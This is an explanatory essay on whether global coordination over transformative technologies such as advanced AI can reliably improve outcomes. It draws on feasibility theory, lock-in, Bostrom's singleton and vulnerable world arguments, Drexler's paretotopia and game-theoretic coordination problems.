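# Can global coordination on transformative technology reliably lead to better outcomes from any starting point?

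## What exactly is being asked?

Global coordination on a technology means that the governments, companies and other bodies with the most power over it decide together what each will do. They might agree on safety tests before anyone releases a product, share the gains, or hold back a dangerous application until they understand it better. A transformative technology is one that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Advanced artificial intelligence is currently the most discussed candidate.

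Several fields bear on whether such coordination would reliably lead to better outcomes. Game theorists study how separate decision-makers end up with results that none of them wanted. Political philosophers ask what makes a proposed society feasible, and historians and political scientists study how societies have changed course and what their treaties achieved. Recent writers on the long-term future also worry about events that permanently close off options.

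Part of the disagreement comes from the wording. An optimist may say that a world of cooperative, well-meaning people could surely become better. A pessimist may answer that some worlds can't be saved. Both can be right, because "better", "any starting point" and "well-meaning" each have several meanings.

### A better world can exist and still be out of reach

Asking whether things could be much better combines two questions. The first is whether there is a possible state of the world that nearly everyone alive would rank far above the present one. This is easy to answer, because a world with today's knowledge and no malaria or famine would qualify, and no law of nature forbids it. The second, harder question is whether people could get there from here without demanding sacrifices that large groups will never make and without passing through a period much worse than today.

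Philosophers discuss the second question as one of political feasibility. *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith 2012) starts from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if people could actually bring it about. It develops this into a categorical test, which rules proposals out, and a comparative test, which ranks the rest. *Feasibility Constraints for Political Theories* (Lawford-Smith 2010) holds that a feasible outcome must be accessible, meaning that some agent could take a series of steps from here to there, and stable, meaning that it would last once reached. Lawford-Smith imagines a powerful body that makes the world equal by seizing wealth from rich countries under threat of nuclear attack. This equality is accessible but not stable, because the rich countries retaliate and it soon ends.

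An outcome can be accessible without being stable, or stable without being accessible. In *The concept of feasibility and its role in moral and political philosophy*, Guillery illustrates the first possibility with a spinning top, which one can balance on its point but which will not stay there. His example of the second is anarchism. Human nature might block every route to a stateless society, yet people might live in one perfectly well if it had somehow come about. Electoral reform in Britain is a somewhat similar case. As Guillery observes, the British could live under proportional representation without changing much in their natures, but the existing system tends to give most seats to big parties, which have no interest in replacing it.

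The word "reliably" makes this a question about how probable better outcomes are, not just whether they are possible. Lawford-Smith illustrates the difference with Leon, a man in a wheelchair who may be obliged to get all the apples off a tree. His only option is to go for a beer, which has a 99% chance of leaving him drunk and a 1% chance of getting him mechanical apple-picking equipment. By the categorical test, getting the apples picked is feasible for Leon, but it isn't reliable. She therefore adds a comparative test, based on how probable the outcome is if the agent takes the action. Hard constraints, such as the laws of nature or the limits of present technology, rule an outcome out, though some do so only temporarily. Soft constraints, such as an economic system or a religion, make it less likely.

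A good first step is weaker evidence of later success than it seems. Lawford-Smith cites Bill Gates's argument that cutting carbon emissions by 30% by 2020 might do nothing to prepare for cutting them by 80% by 2050, because the first target needed only small gains in efficiency, while the second needs radically new technology.

In judging what an agent can do, she ignores whether the agent feels like doing it, but she counts everybody else's motives as part of the circumstances. She borrows an example from the philosopher David Estlund, in which a man called Bill dumps his rubbish in the street. Bill's lack of will does not excuse him, but it does limit what his neighbours can achieve with a recycling scheme. In a world whose main actors all mean well, the whole group, treated as one agent, is limited only by things like technology, resources and institutions, because its members' motives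 no longer count as circumstances. Each actor alone is also limited by how the others are expected to behave. A treaty can therefore be feasible for the group but infeasible for every member acting separately, and coordination is supposed to close that gap.

Philosophers disagree about whether a path must have acceptable moral costs to count as feasible. Lawford-Smith reports that Allen Buchanan wants a good theory to be "morally accessible", meaning that the transition it calls for is free of unacceptable moral costs. Juha Räikkä includes such costs in feasibility itself. Guillery objects that this confuses whether people can get somewhere with whether getting there is worth it. The objection seems right, at least for this report's purposes. A path can be feasible even if it crosses a transition valley, a stretch where things are worse than at the start. How often progress requires crossing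 one is an empirical question.

Guillery mainly argues that "feasible" has no single meaning, because whether something is feasible depends on which facts one holds fixed. The wording of the coordination question largely settles which facts those are. Intentions and the ability to coordinate can vary, but the starting point is fixed, meaning the initial technology, institutions, distribution of power and beliefs. It is easy to break this condition, for example by arguing that well-meaning governments would soon agree about the risks, which changes the governments' beliefs as well as their motives.

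### How a world gets stuck

Two countries developing the same new technology may both skip safety tests because either would fall behind if it tested alone. This is an equilibrium, a state in which no actor gains by changing only its own behaviour. It is also a coordination failure, an outcome worse for everyone than another they could have reached by acting together, because both countries would prefer that they both test.

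If both countries start testing and both gain, the change is a Pareto improvement, meaning it makes someone better off and no one worse off. Large reforms rarely meet that standard without compensation. A company with an unsafe product loses its market, for example, so its owners have good reason to fight the reform. Sometimes the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, and then everyone can agree out of self-interest. Without compensation, calling the reform "better" means weighing one person's gain against another's loss, and well-meaning people disagree about the weights.

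An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. Two countries that are now equally rich and skilled may use different plugs because one wired its houses before its neighbours settled on a standard and the other did so afterwards. Change is still possible, since the first country can replace its plugs if it is willing to pay.

The extreme case is an absorbing state, which a system never leaves once it has entered. Extinction is the clearest example, though human extinction would be absorbing for humanity and perhaps not for civilisation on Earth. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, estimates a greater than 50% chance that another species would rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived.

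Lock-in is harder to define. The obvious definition is a state that society cannot escape, but Forethought rejects it because it excludes some of the most worrying cases, in which powerful people keep society a certain way indefinitely and could change their minds but never do. Forethought prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on which a feature of the world locks in at a given time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before that time and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Lock-in is then a high degree of predictable path dependence, with no sharp boundary between the two because "notably" has no exact threshold. Lock-in can also be good, for example if a good constitution locks in.

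### The readings, and which of them are worth arguing about

In the weakest sense, an outcome is "better" if the world ends up better off than when it started. In a second sense, it is better if the world ends up better off than it would have been without coordination. An outcome can be better in only one of these senses. For example, a world running out of some vital resource may end up poorer than it is today but still far better off than if everyone had fought over what was left.

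On the most demanding reading, "better outcomes" means outcomes near the best possible. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* measures futures against the best feasible one, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and calls a future near-best if it has at least 90% of that value. The gap between a near-best future and one that is merely better than today may be enormous. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a "common-sense eutopia" that is radically better than the present world but only a fraction as good as things could get. Coordination might reliably lead to such a future and still miss nearly all of the possible value.

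Even a narrow target can be a likely outcome if people aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but engineers were trying to build one, and powered flight is now common.

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes aiming for an intermediate state from which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody can yet describe that future. This usefully judges a state by what it can lead to. But this standard also builds in part of the answer, because the essay's provisional list of things any society would want includes the ability to coordinate to avoid war, so a world that learns to coordinate counts as better by definition.

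"Any starting point" can mean every possible one, including a world with no people left and a world with a huge asteroid a week away. It can also mean any point that is not locked in, or just the present one. If "locked in" only means that no path leads anywhere better, then it is true by definition that every other starting point has such a path. Finnveden and his colleagues avoid this circularity by defining lock-in by how far the range of likely outcomes has narrowed, whether or not the remaining outcomes are good.

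"Well-intentioned" is the most ambiguous of the three. A well-intentioned actor may share a single impartial goal with all the others, such as the welfare of everyone counted equally. It may instead put its own group first but prefer mutual cooperation to mutual conflict, as many governments probably do at best. Or it may act on values that others do not hold, as when two devout rulers of different faiths each sincerely try to save the whole world. The obstacles that remain depend on which meaning we choose. If everyone with power shares one impartial goal, they may still keep a bad situation going by mistake, but not out of stubbornness or greed. If well-meaning people hold conflicting values, one of them may be the ruler who permanently sets society's course. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) therefore ask, in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, how far moral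 views will converge and whether groups whose views stay far apart can reach a near-best future through compromise and trade.

Some combinations of these readings are plainly false. Taken literally, "any starting point" includes extinction, which leaves nobody to coordinate. Coordination therefore cannot improve on every starting point, or reach a near-best outcome from every one.

Other versions of the claim are true but almost uninformative. If the actors share an impartial goal, have accurate beliefs and can coordinate without using any time or resources, then from any starting point they will do at least as well on average as they would have done separately, since they can always agree to do what they would have done anyway. But they may gain nothing, and the result depends on all three assumptions. If their beliefs are inaccurate, for example, they can confidently agree on a plan that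 makes things worse.

People still disagree about cases that start from the present, or from some other point where the outcome is not locked in. Can actors with a shared goal still fail to act together? Can actors who put their own group first make a deal that holds, when nobody can guarantee keeping it later? If they can, is the result merely better than the alternative, or good enough to call reliable? The hardest question is whether actors with different values would get anywhere near the best future. In that case, good intentions might even be part of the problem.

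### Four states and some invented numbers

An example shows how much these readings can differ. Suppose the world is always in one of four states: "today", "well governed", "locked in badly" or "extinct". It can leave "today" in any decade, but it never leaves the other three. The probabilities below are made up, and they stay constant from decade to decade, although real risks would change.

| From "today" | With coordination | Without coordination |
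|---|---|---|
| Moves to "well governed", per decade | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Moves to "locked in badly", per decade | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Moves to "extinct", per decade | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Stays in "today", per decade | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Ends well eventually | 75% | 33% |
| Has ended well within a century | 67% | 27% |

The 75% is the chance *p* that a coordinated world in "today" ends well. In the next decade, such a world has a 0.15 probability of succeeding and a 0.80 probability of staying put and facing the same odds again. So *p* = 0.15 + 0.80*p*, which gives *p* = 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. Without coordination, the same calculation gives 0.05/0.15, or one third. The result depends only on the probability of success as a share of the total probability of leaving "today", so a coordinated world that moved ten times more slowly in every direction would still have a 75% chance of ending well.

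Coordination more than doubles the chance of a good ending from "today", the only starting point in this world where the outcome is still open. From "locked in badly", the chance is zero with or without coordination. So the claim that coordination reliably works from any starting point is false in this world, even though coordination never hurts.

Even starting from "today", a 75% chance of success is not very reliable when the other 25% of outcomes are permanent failures. To reach 95% with the upward chance still at 0.15 per decade, the two hazards' combined chance, *h*, would have to satisfy 0.15/(0.15 + *h*) = 0.95, which puts *h* at about 0.008 per decade. The hazards now total 0.05, so they would have to fall by a factor of more than six. Speed alone is not a realistic substitute, because with the hazards unchanged, the chance of reaching "well governed" would have to rise to 0.95 per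 decade, and the whole transition would be over within ten years.

The chance of ending well from the locked-in state is zero only if "never" is meant strictly. If that state has a 0.01 chance per decade of falling back to "today" under coordination, and no other exit, the long-run chance of ending well becomes 88% from either state (0.15/0.17). But leaving the locked-in state would take a thousand years on average, and fewer than one in ten such worlds would leave within a century, so a claim of reliability needs a deadline as well as a percentage.

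The success rate can also stay the same when coordination replaces one danger with another. Suppose coordination eliminates the risk of extinction but raises the chance of bad lock-in from 0.03 to 0.05 per decade, perhaps because a united world makes its mistakes everywhere at once. The chance of ending well is still exactly 75%, but the other 25% of worlds now all end in bad lock-in, with people alive in them.

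## Why might coordination be enough?

The argument that coordination would be enough rests on two claims. The first is that without global coordination, the world will probably end up in a bad state, or at least one nobody chose. The second is that a coordinated civilisation, even one no cleverer than ours, could eventually do almost anything physics allows. If both claims are right, coordination is necessary for a good future and nearly enough to secure one.

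### What separate powers may be unable to do

In *What is a Singleton?*, Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. This agency can fend off any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and who holds which land. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could qualify, but a singleton doesn't need a government. If every advanced culture came to accept the same basic values, Bostrom would count them as one agency. He would do the same if everyone adopted a moral code detailed enough to coordinate their actions. Such a code could spread because its followers favoured each other, so outsiders gained by adopting it.

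All singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems. Bostrom lists several problems that may be insoluble without one, including arms races, a scramble for space in which rival colonists use up the resources they are competing for, and a single group using a decisive technological lead to dispossess everyone else. He also includes evolution, because selection may not favour creatures anyone would want to exist.

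A singleton has this ability by definition, so the argument doesn't show that an actual world government would have it, or that the world can get such a government. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His main evidence is the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. Better surveillance and lie detection might strengthen this trend, while wider use of cryptography might make centralised control harder.

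Fourteen years later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom gave a reason why a civilisation might need this ability to survive. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main illustration is a version of history with "easy nukes". Suppose the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments might have closed the physics departments, but the secret would have leaked, or scientists abroad would have rediscovered it, and glass is everywhere. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that a real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or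 highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons.

The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everybody condemns, and there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many people put themselves first, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

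Good intentions among governments would remove only part of this danger. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If each could destroy a city, governments would have to watch their own populations closely enough to catch nearly every attempt. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones while software looks for suspicious movements. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP.

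Governments' intentions matter much more in a case Bostrom calls "safe first strike", where a weapon gives a decisive advantage to whichever state attacks first, although every state would be better off if none used it. Leaders who knew they all shared an impartial goal would have little reason to strike. Leaders who put their own countries first would need an agreement and some assurance that the others would keep it. Bostrom says the solution "becomes trivial" with effective global governance, because the governing body can prohibit the weapon and send inspectors.

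A modest improvement in people's motives would achieve much less. Bostrom considers a dangerous technology that gives each user a small private benefit. If people became twice as altruistic, so that they would give up a benefit of 2% instead of only 1%, this would avert disaster only if the benefit was between 1% and 2%.

Bostrom comes close to saying that coordination would be enough. He says that preventive policing and effective global governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities, and that people could then safely go on inventing things even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. But the word "effective" assumes that much of the problem is already solved, since a body that can compel every state to comply has overcome the main difficulty. He argues only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true, and he doesn't judge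 whether the protection would be worth the risk of oppression.

His point about timing matters more for starting points. The superpowers lived with the threat of nuclear annihilation for decades and achieved only limited disarmament. Negotiating a solution to a new danger could take as long, but the warning might come only days or hours ahead. So a world that draws a black ball before it has built the necessary institutions may be unable to avoid catastrophe, even if its governments are then willing to cooperate.

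### A future nobody chose

Competition can also lead to a bad future without any explosion. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition between actors leads the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future is not bad by definition. A compromise that the dominant actors could have agreed on in advance counts as chosen rather than evolutionary, even if none of them likes it much.

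Assadi's historical example is agriculture. Farming gets more food out of an acre than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people and tended to win when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. Even if every band meant well by its own members, the result would have been the same.

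The modern world looks less driven by competition than this. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks this makes them less competitive. He gives two reasons why this freedom from competition may not last. First, if people can extract only so much wealth from given resources, income per head must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then push it back down to subsistence. Second, technology currently changes too fast for selection to weed out the institutions that suit it badly, but selection will have time to do so if progress slows down.

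Assadi sees three ways out. The most obvious is a world government, which could ban practices that are profitable for each country but that nobody wants in the long run. Countries might form one voluntarily, or a country whose economy suddenly pulled ahead might conquer the rest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and a similar acceleration might take a country that starts at 15% to 95%. Assadi notes that political units have tended to get larger, but also that no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government would also have to last, and even a million years would be only a tiny fraction of the time that life on Earth has left.

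Strong multilateral coordination might do the same job without a central authority. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, then each moved along by one every day. They watched each other, so no outside authority had to enforce the rules. States find this harder, partly because they hide their strengths and nothing binds them to their promises. Assadi thinks better technology might help with both, but it might equally help people deceive each other. Agreement would also be easier if people's values converged, which could happen if many moral disputes turn out to be disputes about facts.

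If defence were much easier than attack, coordination would be unnecessary, because a group could ignore its competitors and still survive. The Andaman Islanders, in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life while farmers took over the continents, because for a long time no farmers could reach them by ship. Distance may offer similar protection in space, because in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies out of each other's reach.

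If an evolutionary future is inevitable when none of these conditions holds, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong multilateral coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Someone who puts each of these at 50% must accept at least a 12.5% chance of an evolutionary future. To get this minimum below 1%, they would have to be nearly 80% confident of each way out, assuming the ones before it had failed. Assadi doesn't recommend particular numbers, and he sets aside the chance that humanity dies out first. He aims to show that only someone with very confident views about the future can dismiss the possibility.

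The argument supports a slightly weaker claim than supporters of coordination need. Coordination isn't strictly necessary, since a defensive advantage would also work. It also isn't sufficient, because a world government only makes it possible for people to choose their future. They would still have to use that opportunity, and Assadi notes that choosing well would also take a great deal of knowledge about long-run consequences.

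### Competitors who can't be bargained with

In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that people often treat as one. The first is negative-sum competition, a form of coordination failure whose standard example is an arms race. All the participants would prefer to stop, so they share an interest in coordinating, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help them do it.

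The problem is harder when good values are themselves a handicap. Many people hope they aren't, based on what Paul Christiano calls the "strategy-stealing assumption". For example, a utilitarian competing with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips can copy everything the machine does to gain resources, and behave differently only when it is time to spend them. If this always works, good values put nobody at a disadvantage.

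Carlsmith's main counterexample is what he calls "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust that reaches a new galaxy might burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. The utilitarian and the paperclip maker can't copy this without destroying the resources they came for. They could agree with each other to slow down, but not with a locust, because the locust wants to burn resources quickly. More ordinary handicaps include refusing to lie or steal, having frail human bodies to protect, and stopping to think before acting.

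If all the main actors mean well, there are no locusts among them at the start. But someone could design one later, or one could evolve through generations of small changes that each favour faster growth. The well-meaning actors would therefore have to prevent such agents from arising, or at least from growing powerful. This is still coordination, but its purpose is now to suppress whoever would refuse a deal, rather than to make one that suits everyone. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a lot of this, though he finds the necessary degree of control frightening.

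It is unclear how much depends on this. A commenter on the talk puts the chance that defence will have the advantage in space at about 80%, and infers that ignoring locusts entirely would lose perhaps 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare. He also grants that a locust world might contain something of value, because its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and so might be conscious.

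### How little a patient civilisation needs

The boldest claim about what a coordinated world could do comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, explains his "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". A set of capabilities exceeds this threshold if a wise singleton with them could take over much of the accessible universe. A singleton is internally coordinated and has no opponents, and a wise one is patient and savvy about existential risks, which are risks of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential.

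The level of ability required appears to be low. According to the summary, current human intelligence is enough, and so are some sets of skills that are strong in only a few narrow areas. Limited ability can be enough because a civilisation that never fights itself or wipes itself out has time to make slow progress. It can spend ten thousand years on a technology that a cleverer one would develop in ten. It can also leave dangerous inventions alone, because no rival will build them first. The resources it could eventually reach would support at least 10<sup>85</sup> computational operations, equivalent to about 10<sup>58</sup> human lives run as computer emulations.

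If Bostrom is right, the technology and talent a world starts with hardly limit how far it can go, provided it is alive, united and wise. This is probably the best argument that global coordination can reliably lead to better outcomes from a very wide range of starting points.

But the longer a "wise" civilisation relies on patience, the more cautious it has to be. Suppose the slow route takes 10,000 years, or 100 centuries. A civilisation that runs a 1% risk of destroying itself in each century has a 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%, chance of lasting that long. If the risk is 10% per century, its chance falls to about one in 38,000. For a 95% chance, it must keep the risk down to about 0.05% per century through hundreds of changes of leadership.

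Coordination alone doesn't provide that caution, since a united world can still approve a reckless experiment. Some hope the caution will come with time. On this view, humanity's power has been growing faster than its wisdom, and existential risk will become extremely low once wisdom catches up. Bostrom, the philosopher Toby Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan have all suggested something like this. According to a summary of David Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, however, nobody has made the argument precise. Thorstad tries two ways to make it precise and finds neither convincing.

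The threshold also measures only how far a civilisation can spread. A singleton that filled a billion galaxies with something worthless, or even with misery, would pass. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) makes a related point about Bostrom's "Maxipok", the principle that people who care equally about all times should make reducing existential risk their only priority. The essay argues that this would make sense if likely futures were dichotomous in value, but that many interventions can substantially change the long-term future in other ways.

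### When there is enough to share

Both the threshold and the singleton assume that the world is already united. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk that he turned into an article in 2024, Eric Drexler argues that self-interested actors might also choose to cooperate if there were soon to be vastly more resources to share. He expects advanced AI to make this abundance possible by automating production. "Paretotopian" combines "Pareto" and "utopian", and describes futures that leave almost everyone better off and almost no one worse off.

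Suppose two parties each hold half of the world's resources, or 0.5 of a total of 1, and the total is about to grow by a factor of *g*. If they share it equally, each gets 0.5*g*. One party could instead bid for 90%, which would give it 0.9*g* if it succeeded. Assume that a failed bid leaves the bidder with its original 0.5.

Drexler assumes that utility is logarithmic, which means that doubling someone's resources always adds the same amount to their utility, whether they were rich or poor before. Compared with where the bidder started, an equal share is then worth ln *g*, a successful bid is worth ln(1.8*g*) and a failed bid is worth nothing. So the bid pays only if its chance of success is greater than

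ln *g* / ln(1.8*g*).

The table's last column gives the corresponding figure for a bidder with linear utility, meaning that it values each extra unit as much as the one before.

| Total grows by a factor of | Equal share | Successful bid | Bid pays above (logarithmic) | Bid pays above (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.35 | 41% | 29% |
| 10 | 5 | 9 | 80% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 900 | 92% | 56% |

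A party with slightly worse than even odds of winning should try to grab 90% of the total if the total grows by only half, but if it grows a thousandfold, the party should settle for an equal share unless it is almost certain to win.

The extra utility from winning 90% instead of half is ln 1.8 in every row, so under this assumption growth discourages greed only by raising the value of the equal share, which the bidder stands to lose. Drexler's article points out that someone who lives on $100,000 a year would probably care much more about getting $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million, although logarithmic utility rates the two improvements equally. If so, a bidder facing a thousandfold expansion would need even better odds than 92%.

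If utility is linear, however, the bid is worth making if its chance of success is above 56%, even after thousandfold growth, and more growth will hardly raise that figure. Assadi makes this objection to Drexler, noting that logarithmic utility is only a contingent fact about human psychology today. He also quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argues from empirical evidence that as people get richer, they do become satiated quickly enough for conflict to lose its appeal. That is encouraging about individuals, but a government that wants resources to outgun its neighbours may not become satiated at all.

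The argument also assumes that a party whose bid fails loses its share of the growth, which happens only if the other party holds out. When the total grows by half, accepting a 10% share would leave the other party 70% poorer than before, so it has a strong reason to resist. When the total grows a thousandfold, the same 10% would make it 200 times richer, and refusing would mean giving up nearly all of that to punish an unfair offer. Abundance therefore weakens the motive to resist a grab as well as the motive to attempt one. This gives the weaker party a commitment problem, because it has to convince the bidder that it would refuse despite the loss.

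Drexler names several limits. The parties must foresee the whole expansion and treat it as a single decision. A thousandfold increase is roughly seventeen successive increases of 50%, and if the parties bargain over each step separately, with only that step's gain at stake, the bid is worth making above 41% every time. Some goods are also positional, meaning that people value them as signs of rank, and growth can't give everyone a higher rank. Drexler thinks that great wealth for all would reduce this problem but that a desire for power over others would remain. He also believes that defence can keep unequally rich actors safe from each other, but says that this needs further investigation.

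Because the decision requires foresight, much of the 2018 talk is about how to prepare for it. Drexler thinks the technologies policymakers currently find credible are quite different from those that are physically realistic. He therefore wants researchers and unofficial diplomats to draft agreements in advance, starting from developments that already sound plausible, such as cheap solar power. When events discredit the old assumptions, governments would have a plan to turn to, and each would know that the others knew about it. His approach depends on finishing this preparation in time, and waiting for a vulnerability to appear before building global governance has the same weakness.

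### Setting out without a destination

A coordinated world would still have to decide what to aim for. Aiming for viatopia, an intermediate state proposed by Forethought, would let people start before they agree on a final goal. MacAskill compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who can climb to higher ground and look around even if they don't know where they ought to end up.

Viatopia generalises MacAskill and Ord's earlier proposal for a "long reflection". This is a stable period in which the world is safe from calamity and people debate the nature of the good life and work out what the most flourishing society would be. The long reflection is one candidate for viatopia.

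MacAskill contrasts this approach with two older ones. Utopians decide on an ideal society and then try to build it. He argues that their record is poor because each generation has been confident in its ideal, and its descendants have found obvious faults in it. Other reformers avoid grand visions and solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering" and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism". MacAskill sees much to like in this, but doubts that it would work when superintelligent AI arrives and many huge problems appear at once. For example, societies would have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to become wiser and better coordinated. They couldn't settle this with a piecemeal approach, which might lead them to favour quick wins.

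This is a little unfair to piecemeal reformers, who could rank problems by how hard the damage would be to undo. They would then make much the same choices as someone following MacAskill's own advice to keep a wide variety of futures possible.

A long reflection also has to be protected from competition. If some groups stop to think while others keep expanding, those who stopped may have little left to decide about by the time they finish, one of the handicaps Carlsmith lists. So the world needs strong coordination before the reflection can begin, which raises the usual objections to holding back competition. Carlsmith fears stagnation and an end to experimentation. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Assadi cites, suspects that a world government without rivals would decay, as ageing firms and legal systems seem to.

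One answer is that a united world could still be diverse. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain many different societies, which could try different things and learn from each other. Forethought's concept also covers arrangements other than a single worldwide pause, and its provisional list of desirable conditions includes ways of helping better arguments win over time. But the list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. That is in tension with keeping options open, because the people doing the reflecting might conclude that the arrangements were a mistake.

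## Can actors who share a goal still fail to act together?

Even if all the powerful actors want the same thing, they can fail to act together, because each acts on its own beliefs, which may be wrong about the others or about the world. This should be the easiest case for coordination, since nobody has to give anything up to reach a deal.

### Two hunters and a stag

Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and each then gets a payoff of 4. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Either can instead catch a hare, which is worth 3 whatever the other does. Game theorists call this the stag hunt. It has two equilibria, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares, and both hunters prefer the first.

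If a hunter thinks the other will turn up with probability *q*, going for the stag is worth 4*q* on average. It makes sense to go only if 4*q* is at least 3, so the hunter must be at least 75% confident that the other will turn up. In a larger group, each hunter needs more confidence in every other member. If the hunt takes ten people who decide independently, a hunter has to be about 97% confident in each of the other nine, because 0.97<sup>9</sup> is roughly 0.75.

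These hunters agree about which outcome is best, but each cares only about their own dinner. Suppose they share an impartial goal instead, and both want the total to be as large as possible. The total is 8 if both hunt the stag, 6 if both hunt hares and 3 if they do different things. The stag is now the better choice if

8*q* + 3(1 − *q*) ≥ 3*q* + 6(1 − *q*),

which gives *q* ≥ 37.5%. The required confidence halves because a hunter who stays away now minds that the other might go hungry. But two hunters who both expect hares will still hunt hares, since switching alone would cut the total from 6 to 3. A shared goal makes the good outcome easier to reach, but whether they reach it depends on what they expect of each other at the start. Experimenters have used games like this to see which outcome real groups settle on.

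### Why confirming a plan can go on for ever

Agreeing on a plan beforehand, the obvious remedy, can be surprisingly hard. Halpern and Moses (1990) explain why in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, using the example of two army divisions camped on hilltops above an enemy in the valley. The divisions will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack without being certain that the other will too.

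General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn. The message arrives, but A doesn't know that, so A won't attack yet. B therefore sends a confirmation, which also arrives. But B doesn't know that it arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it. So B waits for A to confirm the confirmation, and A then has the same problem.

No plan avoids this problem. If a plan worked, there would be a smallest number of delivered messages with which both generals attack. That number can't be zero, because B would then never have heard of the attack. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. One fewer message would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the assumption that this was the smallest number. So the only way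 to guarantee that neither general attacks alone is for neither ever to attack.

The generals lack common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each messenger who gets through adds only one more level. A public announcement can supply all the levels at once, as Halpern and Moses show with a puzzle about muddy children. Alice and Bob each have a muddy forehead and can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, which both already knew. He then asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and both say no. Alice reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes, so hers must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and when their father asks again, both say yes. If he had told each of them privately, neither could have worked it out.

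Strictly speaking, even an announcement doesn't create common knowledge, because listeners take it in at slightly different moments. People still coordinate, so they must usually need something weaker. Halpern and Moses note that the generals could easily have a plan under which, if one attacks, the other very probably will too.

### When nearly sure is good enough

*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) works out what happens if the generals accept a small risk. In this version, only A knows whether the enemy is prepared, and any attack on a prepared enemy fails. Suppose the enemy is prepared 10% of the time and each messenger has a 1% chance of getting lost. If A messages B and attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared, and B attacks whenever the message arrives, they win 99% of the time when the enemy is unprepared, without any confirmations.

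The difficulty returns if each general decides alone at dawn whether to follow the rule. Morris and Shin take this version from Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), in which two players have to coordinate but only one of them learns which of two games they are in. Suppose a general gains 1 from a successful attack, loses 10 by taking part in a failed one, and gets 0 by staying put. If B hears nothing, there is a 92% chance that the enemy is prepared, so B stays put. If A sends a message and gets no reply, either the message or the reply got lost. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.3%, because a reply can get lost only if the message arrived. A would therefore lose about 4.5 on average by attacking, so A stays put too. B, knowing this, won't attack without a further confirmation, and the same reasoning applies after any number of messages. More reliable messengers don't help,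 because the sender of the last message always thinks it is more likely to have been lost than delivered.

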